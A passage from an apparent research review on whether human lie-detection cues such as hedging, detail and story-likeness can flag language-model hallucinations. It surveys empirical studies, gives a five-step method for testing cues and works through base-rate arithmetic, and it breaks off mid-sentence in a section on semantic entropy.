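CBCA counts admitted gaps and doubts in favour of an account because liars think they sound suspicious. For a model, the closest thing to that motive is a scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3.

Suppose a correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model's guess has probability *p* of being correct. If "I don't know" also loses 3 points, guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If "I don't know" scores 0, guessing is better only when *p* is above 0.6. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained models under both rules. As questions became less familiar, the models penalized for "I don't know" guessed more, while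 the others increasingly declined to answer. A confident tone may therefore reflect the scoring rule and be only weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

A model whose training rewards guessing should sound confident whether it is right or wrong, which would make expressed doubt a poor cue. If training has instead linked doubt to missing information, doubts should appear more often in wrong answers, the reverse of what CBCA expects. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) found a weak version of this reversal in five open models (AUC 0.56). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a rater following CBCA would have given more credit to the wrong answers.

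The models' answers rarely acknowledged even an obvious gap in the question. Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from half of the prompts. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the responses to these prompts were requests for clarification or refusals. Only 5.7% of the answers included the assumption behind them or a mention of the missing context. However, the models had been instructed to answer concisely, which may have made such remarks less common.

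### Typical detail in place of missing facts

The best case for applying these cues to models is that false answers may read as more generic than true ones, for reasons unrelated to lying. A model that lacks a fact still has plenty of information about what such facts usually look like, and it may produce a typical one. The most relevant human cues would be CBCA's unusual details and unexpected complications, along with sequentiality, which was higher in imagined stories. In the two suitcase illustrations, a kind employee and a sinking heart are typical details, while the smell of floor polish is a less typical one.

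Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns a "blind guess" during fine-tuning. Some training questions have answers that the model cannot connect to anything it learned earlier, but it can still reduce its errors by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. To test this, they trained a Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions, where the answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. The predictions of a second model, whose training answers were spread evenly over A to D, moved towards an even spread.

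A generic answer can be vague, such as "a town in Australia", or typical but specific, such as "Sydney", and the difference matters for detection. The evidence mostly suggests that confabulated answers aren't vague. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) had models from the older Pythia family complete sentences about real and made-up people, such as one stating where a person was born. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a simple classifier could usually distinguish real names from made-up ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.9. Yet the larger models favored naming a specific place even when the person didn't exist. Only the smallest ones favored wording such as "a region in his country".

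Training can change that preference. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, sampled 20 answers to each question and trained models to give the most precise answer on which at least 16 agreed. If the sampled birthdays differed but the year was the same, the target was the year. The trained models gave vaguer answers more often where the original model had been less confident. But a correct year is not a confabulation, even if the model lacks the exact date, so vagueness in such a model would be a sign of missing information but not of falsehood.

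The evidence for typical detail is stronger but mixed. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured how well known each answer was by counting the Wikipedia language editions that covered it. For ChatGPT, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were better known than the correct ones. If the model picked at random from the same pool, about half would be better known, so the lower end of that range is not evidence that it tends to choose famous names.

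| Question | ChatGPT's wrong answers | The correct answers to those questions | ChatGPT's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 5 | 21 | 28 |
| Song performer | 39 | 31.5 | 64 |
| Player's birthplace | 186 | 75 | 132 |

The wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave fit the hypothesis well. They were famous cities, and only 13% of them were distinct, so the same few came up often. The wrong performers it named were slightly better known than the correct ones, but the wrong directors were much more obscure than the correct ones.

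A reader who doesn't know the truth can only compare an answer with other answers. In that comparison, a famous name was a sign of error only for birthplaces. For films and songs, the names in ChatGPT's correct answers were better known than those in its wrong ones, probably because it has more information about famous works, whose directors and performers are often famous too. A reader who distrusted typical answers would have been misled on two of the three kinds of question. These results come from an old model, GPT-3.5, but the problem could affect any model that does better on well-known subjects.

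Machine text can also seem generic when nothing in it is false. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that names such as Elara and Elias recurred in stories they collected from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if there were only 14 equally common names. The researchers attribute part of this repetition to human raters, whose preference for familiar text influences training.

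*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and five models wrote stories for the same film images. One of the models used to measure predictability had, in effect, about 14 equally likely choices for each next token in the human stories, but only three or four in the machine-written ones. These differences are between human and machine writing, and a model's true answers may be just as predictable as its false ones.

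The typical-detail hypothesis therefore needs a comparison within one model. Researchers would collect the model's true and false answers to the same kind of question, about equally well-known subjects, and measure how common the details in each set are. The hypothesis would be refuted for that model and kind of question if the details in the false answers were no more common than those in the true ones. If a difference disappeared after further training, it would be specific to one version of the model, and users would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

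## Measured differences in machine-written text

Many researchers have compared machine text with human text, or true answers from one source with false answers from another, rather than true and false answers from the same model. They report some large differences, but these may come from who wrote the texts, what instructions the writers had, or how much they wrote.

### Hotel reviews by people and by chatbots

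*Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared 1,200 hotel reviews written by honest travellers, people paid to invent a stay, and ChatGPT. The human reviews came from a set of Chicago hotel reviews that researchers often use to train lie detectors. The study also compared 900 human and machine news headlines. In both the reviews and the headlines, the machine text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive than the human text, and harder to read. Classifiers told machine from human text with 66% to 86% accuracy, whereas people usually manage about 50%.

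Markowitz and colleagues count every ChatGPT review as false, because the model invented the stay. The title of the journal version, listed on Stanford's *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* page, calls such text "inherently false AI communication". But a difference between ChatGPT's reviews and those of honest travellers could come from the falsehood or from ChatGPT's usual style.

Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, compared all three groups in pairs, which helps separate these explanations. They estimated 13 traits of each writer, such as age, empathy and openness, from the wording of 400 reviews per group, then trained classifiers on those traits alone. The last column gives the *d* equivalent to each AUC, assuming normally distributed scores.

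| Comparison | AUC | Equivalent *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and honest people | 0.966 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT and lying people | 0.925 | 2.0 |
| Honest and lying people | 0.678 | 0.65 |

The classifier separated ChatGPT from the human liars far better than it separated the liars from honest travellers. Neither ChatGPT nor the liars had stayed at the hotels, so a classifier that responded mainly to invention should have struggled to tell them apart. This classifier must therefore have detected mostly the difference between ChatGPT and people.

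On most traits, ChatGPT's reviews were slightly closer to the liars' reviews than to the honest ones. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a model writes it. However, ChatGPT and the liars were both assigned to write a positive review of a named hotel, while the travellers on TripAdvisor were not, and the shared assignment alone could make ChatGPT's reviews more like the liars'.

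Markowitz and colleagues report that machine text was more descriptive than human text, but Giorgi and colleagues say the same study found ChatGPT less descriptive than lying humans. Both can be true if the liars wrote the most descriptive text and the honest travellers the least.

ChatGPT's reviews varied less than people's on most traits. Its style also depends on the version and the settings. The default settings produced reviews less like human writing than the more creative settings used in the main comparison. GPT-4's reviews were generally closer to human ones, and the writers' ages and genders estimated from them did not differ measurably from those of the human writers.

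*MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) extended the comparison to ten languages, with 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4. The table gives the averages for the English reviews, with standard deviations in brackets and *d* calculated from these figures. The analytic index is the combined percentage of articles and prepositions minus that of pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations.

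| Feature | Human reviews | GPT-4 reviews | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic index | 11.9 (6.8) | 18.6 (5.2) | 1.11 |
| Adjectives (%) | 13.7 (8.6) | 15.5 (5.5) | 0.25 |
| Reading ease | 66.3 (29.0) | 54.6 (17.1) | −0.49 |
| Number of words | 49.2 (54.7) | 55.7 (28.5) | 0.15 |

Only the analytic index shows a large difference, and Ignat and colleagues found no reliable difference in that index in Chinese, French or Spanish. In German, GPT-4 used fewer adjectives than people did. A cue for machine writing in one language can therefore fail or reverse in another. A fine-tuned classifier, which could use any pattern in the text, was right 94.8% of the time across all ten languages.

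Some of the patterns resemble those in the Chicago reviews. GPT-4's English reviews named cities such as Bucharest and Ankara more often than real reviews did, and the paid writers' reviews likewise named Chicago more often, perhaps for the same reason. Real reviews more often mentioned the reception, the bathroom and the shower. Ignat and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its style, tone and sentence structure consistent, which may partly explain why its reviews varied less.

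MAiDE-up contains no false reviews written by people and no true reviews written by a machine, so a classifier that recognised only GPT-4's style would score as well on it as one that recognised invented content. To distinguish the two, researchers could have GPT-4 write reviews from real guests' notes and check whether the classifier flagged those too.

### How story-like are hallucinated replies?

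Sui and colleagues' finding that hallucinated replies are more story-like is more relevant to judging a chatbot's answer, because they compared replies with and without hallucinations. They measured narrativity with a language model they had fine-tuned on Reddit posts labelled as stories or non-stories. The model estimates the probability that each reply is a story. Their classifiers of this kind had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 on labelled test sets, so the measure is imperfect.

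In FaithDial, hallucinated replies had a reported average of 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518, with a common standard deviation of 0.181. These figures give a *d* of 0.102/0.181, or about 0.56.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | *d* | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 61% |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 60% |
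| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the false ones on request | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 52% |

The effect in FaithDial is about as large as the typical effect for a CBCA or RM total, but it comes from people who added unsupported material to a conversation. For BEGIN, Sui and colleagues report a single average across human and machine replies, so the models' share of the effect is unknown.

In HaluEval, using narrativity to tell false replies from true ones would work barely better than guessing. The median scores were nearly identical (0.669 for false replies and 0.664 for true ones), and the 75th percentile was higher for true replies. False replies had a higher average because more of the true replies had very low scores.

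Even this small effect may be weak evidence about confabulation. Researchers asked ChatGPT to write plausible false replies, so it was following an instruction rather than filling a gap in its information. The true replies were reference answers that came with the source dialogues, so the two groups differ in authorship as well as truth.

In the other two collections, Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including replies that annotators had marked "generic" or "uncooperative". A generic reply such as "That sounds interesting" makes no factual claim and tells no story. If such replies are common, they could lower the average score of the truthful group even if its informative replies are as story-like as the hallucinated ones.

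Sui and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict the hallucination label from narrativity, with 43,842 observations, which matches the total for the three collections. The coefficient of 0.631 is highly significant, but the predicted chance of a hallucination rises only from 65% at a narrativity of 0.4 to 71% at 0.8. They also describe the hallucinated replies as more coherent, but they base this on a regression of coherence on narrativity, in which narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004).

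The study therefore provides good evidence that, in one collection, people's unsupported replies were more story-like than their supported ones. For language models, it shows only an effect of unknown size in old systems and a very small effect in falsehoods written on request.

### Word patterns and answer length

HaluEval's false answers also differ from its true ones in length, which can mislead researchers looking for subtler patterns. *Beyond ROUGE* (Li and Papalexakis, 2025) gives the average lengths in HaluEval's four parts.

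| Part of HaluEval | False answers | True answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 53.7 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Dialogue | 85.0 | 51.8 | 1.6 |
| Summaries | 325.3 | 239.7 | 1.4 |
| General | 377.7 | 394.3 | 0.96 |

Li and Papalexakis left out the question-answering part because its true answers were consistently short. The dialogue part, which Sui and colleagues used, has the same problem to a lesser degree. A very short reply has little room for a story, so length may account for some or all of the small difference in narrativity.

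Their own detector needs neither a source text nor the model's token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs.
2. Arrange the counts in a table with one row and one column for each word.
3. Reduce the table to a short list of numbers called singular values.
4. Train a classifier on those numbers.

On single answers, the classifier was right about 54% of the time for general answers and summaries, and 68% for dialogue. The higher figure may largely reflect answer length. The squares of a table's singular values add up to the sum of its squared counts. If no word pair occurs twice, that sum equals the number of pairs, which indicates the answer's length. Dialogue replies averaged 9 to 14 pairs, few enough for the detector's 20 numbers to preserve this information.

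To check for such biases, Li and Papalexakis replaced the counts with a record of whether each word pair occurred at all, and found similar results. But this record still shows the number of different word pairs, so the check doesn't rule out length as an explanation.

Reported accuracy reached up to 99% when 40 answers with the same label were pooled. Pooling makes even a weak cue look strong. If independent answers each have a score with *d* = 0.2, the average of *n* scores has *d* = 0.2 × √*n*. Accuracy then rises from 54% for one answer to 74% for 40, where *d* is 1.26. But pooling answers this way requires already knowing that all 40 are true or all 40 are false, so the method can't check a single answer.

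### Word frequency in training data

If models fall back on familiar phrases when they lack a fact, how often an answer's words appear in the training data might reveal errors. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested this with two RedPajama models, whose training text is public. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues searched 1.3 trillion tokens for word sequences from three sets of questions and from the models' answers.

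In the two sets where models had to answer from memory, they made slightly fewer errors on questions with more familiar wording (AUC about 0.6). Answer frequency was harder to interpret. Very common answers were often wrong, which fits the typical-detail hypothesis, while rarer ones tended to be genuine names. But when models had to take the answer from a supplied passage, more frequent answers were more likely to be correct.

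Token probabilities predicted errors better than any frequency count. Adding frequency counts to the probabilities raised a simple decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 71.2% to 72.8% on another. On the third, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but results varied widely between runs. The combined method needs token probabilities, which a chatbot's user normally can't see, and a searchable copy of the training text, which few developers publish.

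The wording of the question may be easier to use, because a user can see it without special access. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) analyses 369,837 real questions and finds more hallucination where the question was underspecified or had deeply nested clauses. Rare words and complicated negations made little difference, although they are known to confuse human readers. These features indicate only that a question is risky, not whether a particular answer is false.

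### Comparing an answer with its source

Detectors do better when they can compare the answer with something else. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection in which six models answered questions, wrote summaries or described data from a supplied source. Annotators marked each unsupported or contradictory passage. Itkin's detector uses 33 features to score each word and reaches an AUC of 0.840.

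The method needs the source but not access to the model that wrote the answer. Its "text" features include whether each word appears in the source, and others estimate whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. Word order also helped a great deal, because unsupported words come in runs. The next word was unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported word, compared with 0.6% after a supported one.

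Itkin also used a small language model to measure how predictable each word was. These scores partly reflected which model had written the text rather than whether the text was supported, so the problem with the hotel reviews can recur even within a collection of machine answers. The detector also did worse on a collection it wasn't trained on. Its AUC was 0.634 when Itkin trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on the other collection, and 0.744 when he trained it on the other collection and tested it on RAGTruth.

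Research on speech recognition shows more directly how much a reference text helps detection. Whisper, a program that transcribes speech, sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tried to detect these sentences in transcripts of real recordings. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 62.8% with a correct transcript for comparison and 37.7% without one. The scores of language models that judged the transcripts fell similarly, from 58.7% to 32.8%.

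The table shows how well single features worked in these two studies. The tasks differ, so the fairest comparisons are within one task.

| Feature | Task | AUC | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | Whisper transcripts | 0.50 | The text |
| Share of common function words | Whisper transcripts | 0.51 | The text |
| Phrases that Whisper often invents | Whisper transcripts | 0.54 | The text and a list of phrases |
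| Predictability to GPT-2 | Whisper transcripts | 0.66 | The text and a second model |
| Characters per second | Whisper transcripts | 0.68 | The text and the recording's length |
| Similarity to the correct transcript | Whisper transcripts | 0.82 | A correct transcript |
| Predictability to a small model | RAGTruth answers | 0.55 | The text and a second model |
| Word appears in the source | RAGTruth answers | 0.60 | The source |
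| Drop in support from the source | RAGTruth answers | 0.64 | The source |

The features a reader could see in the text were nearly useless on Whisper transcripts. Predictability can also be calculated from the finished text, but its usefulness depended on the task. Li and Papalexakis found that it did no better than chance on HaluEval (AUC 0.50 to 0.51).

Unlike a chatbot, a speech recogniser makes errors about a recording rather than about the world. In the Whisper study, about one in eight hallucinations escaped all three kinds of detector, including one that used the program's internal activity. Nearly all of these were single small words such as "was", which can fit a sentence so well that only the audio shows nobody said them.

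### Hedging and confident wording

Sadi and colleagues found hedges such as "I think" and "might" more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, but 61% to 83% of wrong answers had no hedge, depending on the model. Among answers with a hedge, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of those without one. Discarding every hedged answer would have reduced the share of wrong answers only from 44% to 40%.

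The models also hedged barely more often when they had to guess what a question meant. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from questions, the share of answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 52%. The models hedged 27% of these wrong answers and 22% of the wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Raters can also disagree about what counts as hedging. The two raters first agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed completely. Another team that interpreted "hedged" differently might therefore get different percentages.

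A much stronger link appeared when models explained their judgements. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label teachers' actions in maths lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea, and give a short reason for each label. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the words of the reason alone whether the label matched that of human experts. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.83.

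Reasons for wrong labels were five times as likely as reasons for correct labels to contain hedges, and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". Reasons for correct labels had more causal words, such as "because", and were shorter for most kinds of label. Contrast words such as "but" and "except", which are slightly more common in honest human accounts, showed no difference between the two groups.

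These cues can be checked using only the model's explanation, but they may not help detect invented facts. A teacher's remark can be ambiguous, so a hedge may reflect real ambiguity in the transcript. When a model invents a birthday, the question may contain nothing that makes the answer look doubtful. The score may also be somewhat too high because Ahtisham and colleagues split the explanations at random, which could have put one model's explanation of a remark in the training set and another model's explanation of the same remark in the test set.

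Models can also state their confidence as a number, but the number is often uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models hedge little because they tend to favour being helpful and decisive.

Hedges and expressions of certainty may be more useful in combination. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot that introduced itself as a licensed professional. A language model judged the reply mostly accurate, but a classifier gave it a 79% chance of being a hallucination, partly because the reply combined many hedges with markers of certainty. A reader could spot this false claim without a classifier, though, and one example can't show how often the combination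 works.

### What readers notice without help

People respond to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants worked with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. They accepted 59% of its wrong turns when it didn't hedge, and 34% when researchers added a hedge to exactly those turns.

That required the researchers to know which turns were wrong. In another condition, the partner hedged when its own estimates were uncertain. It flagged 29 wrong turns, but also 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the errors it did not flag rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The rise may be chance, but it may also mean that imperfect hedging leads people to take unhedged statements as safe.

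In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 for a correct answer to each question, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one. For a question about the Sun's colour from space, the correct answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the blatantly false one was neon green, presented as a secret kept by space agencies. Half the participants also saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate.

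| Answer | Average rating without a warning | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Readers put the three kinds of answer in the right order, and the warning lowered their ratings of false answers without affecting their ratings of correct ones. But even with the warning, they rated subtly false answers above the middle of the scale on average.

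The study doesn't show whether readers relied on wording or on what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues avoided obscure topics, so many participants may have known the answers. They also produced the false answers by asking a model for falsehoods, and some had a sensational tone that a model might not use when it gets a fact wrong. Readers may find ordinary confabulations about unfamiliar subjects harder to spot.

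Readers who are good at recognising AI prose may be no better at spotting what is false in it. In MAiDE-up, ten native speakers correctly sorted 71.5% of 200 reviews into human and machine. They tended to attribute the more complex and formal ones to AI. In the Chicago set, where humans wrote every review, people did little better than chance at picking out the invented ones, according to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*.

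### The direction of each cue

Human lies and model errors tend to differ from true statements in opposite directions on length and expressions of doubt, so a detector tuned on people could rank a model's false answers as more truthful than its true ones. The best-supported cues to human lying are details of time, place and checkable activity, scored by hand. None of these researchers compared counts of such details in true and false answers from the same model, so it is unknown whether the counts differ.

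The table's figures for human lies are values of *d* from Hauch, Gancedo, Vrij and their colleagues. The column for model errors leaves out differences that only distinguish machine text from human text.

| Cue | In human lies | In model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter (0.24) | Longer in three of HaluEval's four parts and in most explanations of wrong labels |
| Details of time, place and the senses | Fewer (0.25 to 0.51) | Not compared |
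| Checkable details | Fewer (0.42) | Not compared |
| Doubts and admitted gaps | CBCA expects fewer, but its motivational criteria differ little (0.13) | More hedges: a weak difference in factual answers, a strong one in explanations of labels |
| Contrast words such as "but" and "except" | Fewer (0.24) | No difference in explanations of labels |
| Words about thinking and reasoning | Fewer, although RM predicts more | More "think" and "realize" but less "because" in explanations of wrong labels |
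| Anger words | More (0.27) | Not compared |
| Story-like or predictable course | Higher sequentiality in imagined stories, which were not lies | Slightly higher narrativity (0.11) in falsehoods written on request |
| Familiar wording | Not compared | No consistent direction: very common answers were often wrong from memory, but more often right when taken from a passage |

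## How to test a cue on a model's answers and read a flag

Existing methods can fill the gaps in that table. A researcher needs true and false claims from the same model, a rule for scoring the cue, and enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model gives fewer checkable details when it is wrong could test this on short answers about how several hundred bridges came to be built.

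### Five steps, and the error that each prevents

1. Ask one model ordinary questions and keep all its answers. If the researcher asks for false answers, or takes the true ones from people, the cue may detect the instruction or the author instead of the error.
2. Split the answers into claims and label each one true, false or unsettled against outside evidence, without looking at the cue scores. Someone who labels by how an answer sounds will build the cue into the labels.
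3. Match each false claim with a true one on topic and length. Otherwise the cue may only detect obscure bridges or long answers.
4. Before comparing the groups, write down the cue, the scoring rule and the expected direction. A researcher who chooses them afterwards can easily mistake a chance pattern for a cue.
5. Take the cut-off from these answers and apply it unchanged to new topics, then to another model. A cue may work only for bridges, or only for one model's style.

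Researchers most often take shortcuts when labelling answers. In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination unless it exactly matched a reference answer, a rule that can reject correct answers worded differently. A looser rule scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and accepts scores of at least 0.3. This rule accepts "John Smith" when the correct answer is "Adam Smith", because one of the two words matches, giving a score of 0.5.

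A researcher testing a cue should also decide how to classify partly correct answers before scoring anything. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into four grades. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

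Labelling errors also hide real effects by shrinking the measured difference between the groups. If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong, a true difference of *d* appears as about *d*(1 − 2*e*). With one label in ten wrong, a *d* of 0.55 appears as 0.44.

To match answers on topic, the researcher can ask the same question many times. When the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, its right and wrong answers concern the same bridge. But this leaves out errors that the model repeats every time, so the researcher also needs pairs of bridges that are about equally well known.

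Matching on length hides any real difference in length, so the researcher should report length as a cue of its own.

Fixing the direction in advance matters because a cue that is more common in human lies can be less common in model errors. A researcher who accepts either direction can present any difference as a success. Testing many cues also makes a false positive more likely. If someone tests 20 independent cues that don't work, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

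A strict version of the last step is to test the cue in another language. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained hallucination detectors on six models' answers in English or Arabic, then tested them on answers to the same questions in the other language. The detectors did worse in the new language for every model. They used the models' internal activity, but a count of words or details is at least as likely to depend on the language.

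### How many answers to collect

A study needs enough answers to have a good chance of finding an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect has the expected size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of answers.

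| *d* | Answers per group | Questions to ask if 10% of answers are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.55 | 52 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 0.11 | 1,300 | 13,000 |

Hand-scored totals for human lies typically give a *d* of 0.55, while the narrativity difference in falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote on request was 0.11. A researcher who expects the larger effect could finish the checking in a few weeks, but detecting the smaller one would take 13,000 questions, and the cue would be right 52% of the time.

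These numbers are minimums because some false answers will have no suitable match and label errors raise the requirement. If label errors reduce the apparent *d* to 0.44, each group needs 81 answers instead of 52. A researcher who tests 20 cues and divides the 5% significance level by 20 to compensate needs about 99 per group.

Claims from the same answer share a subject and a style, so they also provide less information than the same number of claims from separate answers. If each answer contains five false claims whose scores correlate at 0.3, those five count as about 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.3, independent claims.

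### What share of flags is right

Suppose the cue passes every step with a *d* of 0.55, so that a midpoint cut-off classifies 61% of claims correctly. The probability that a flagged claim is confabulated still depends on the base rate of confabulation. The table shows how the cue would classify 1,000 claims.

| | 100 are false | 400 are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 61 | 243 |
| True claims flagged | 353 | 235 |
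| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 51% |
| False claims missed | 39 | 157 |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 7% | 30% |

The cue has the same error rates in both columns. In the 100-false column, there are nine true claims for every false one, so the 39% of true claims that it flags wrongly far outnumber the 61% of false claims that it flags correctly.

At any base rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the share of false claims flagged divided by the share of true claims flagged. Here that ratio is 0.608/0.392, or 1.55. A 10% base rate is odds of 1 to 9, which a flag raises to 1.55 to 9, a probability of 15%. A cue with a *d* of 0.11 multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so its flag raises the probability from 10% to 10.8%.

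A stricter cut-off makes each flag more reliable but catches fewer false claims. At a cut-off that flags only 5% of true claims, the cue flags 45 of the 900 true claims and 14 of the 100 false ones. About 23% of those flags are correct, and the cue misses the other 86 false claims.

At the midpoint cut-off, a correct answer with ten claims will receive about four flags on average, so a rule that rejects any answer containing a flag would reject nearly all long, correct answers.

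### How much models differ in guessing

The base rate varies between models partly because some guess far more readily than others. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, wrote their four grades for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures this tendency. It tests models on short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model cannot search or use other tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

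The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rates differ widely between models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

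The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer fully correctly, not to 59% of all questions. Carbon answered 1,740 of 3,000 questions (58%) correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 1,260, or about 139 questions, which is 4.6% of the total.

The same conversion takes an extra step for Claude Opus 5.5. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 48. Half of its non-correct responses were wrong, which implies that about 65% of all its responses were correct and 17% were wrong.

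The table leaves out partly correct answers when it calculates the share of answers that are wrong. Its last column applies the cue with a *d* of 0.55.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 17% | 21% | 29% |

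Even if the cue worked equally well on all three models, a flag on an answer from Opus would be right nearly five times as often as a flag on one from Argon, because more of Opus's answers are wrong. The difference is therefore not a reason to prefer Opus.

These figures are poor estimates of the base rate in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions so that only an expert would know the answers, whereas people often ask chatbots easier questions or let them search the web. On the other hand, few users tell a chatbot to abstain when unsure. The rates also change between releases. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model scored higher overall.

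Checking a random sample of the claims gives a better estimate of the base rate. If 10 of 100 are false, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 5.5% to 17%. Across that range, between 8% and 25% of the same cue's flags would be right. Since most flags would be wrong even at the upper end, a small sample can be enough to judge whether the cue is good enough for a particular use.

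### Asking the model again

Someone who can question the model again, look inside it or consult a source has more to go on than wording. The best-known method based on repeated questions is semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe the calculation:

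1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" form one group.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group, for instance from its share of the answers.
4. Add up −*p* log *p* over the groups.

DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each date forms its own group with a third of the answers, so the semantic entropy is log 3, or 1.10. Three identical wrong dates would score 0. The method can therefore detect arbitrary answers that change between samples, but it misses errors that a model repeats.

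Sampling several answers also takes more work than reading one. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the question as safe if at least 18 were acceptable, so their scores measure how risky a question is more than whether a particular answer is true. In their tests on older models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.5, the usefulness of any single score varied greatly with the model and the questions.

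To make detection steadier, they combined several scores under a limit on false alarms. The method starts with calibration questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, a new question receives

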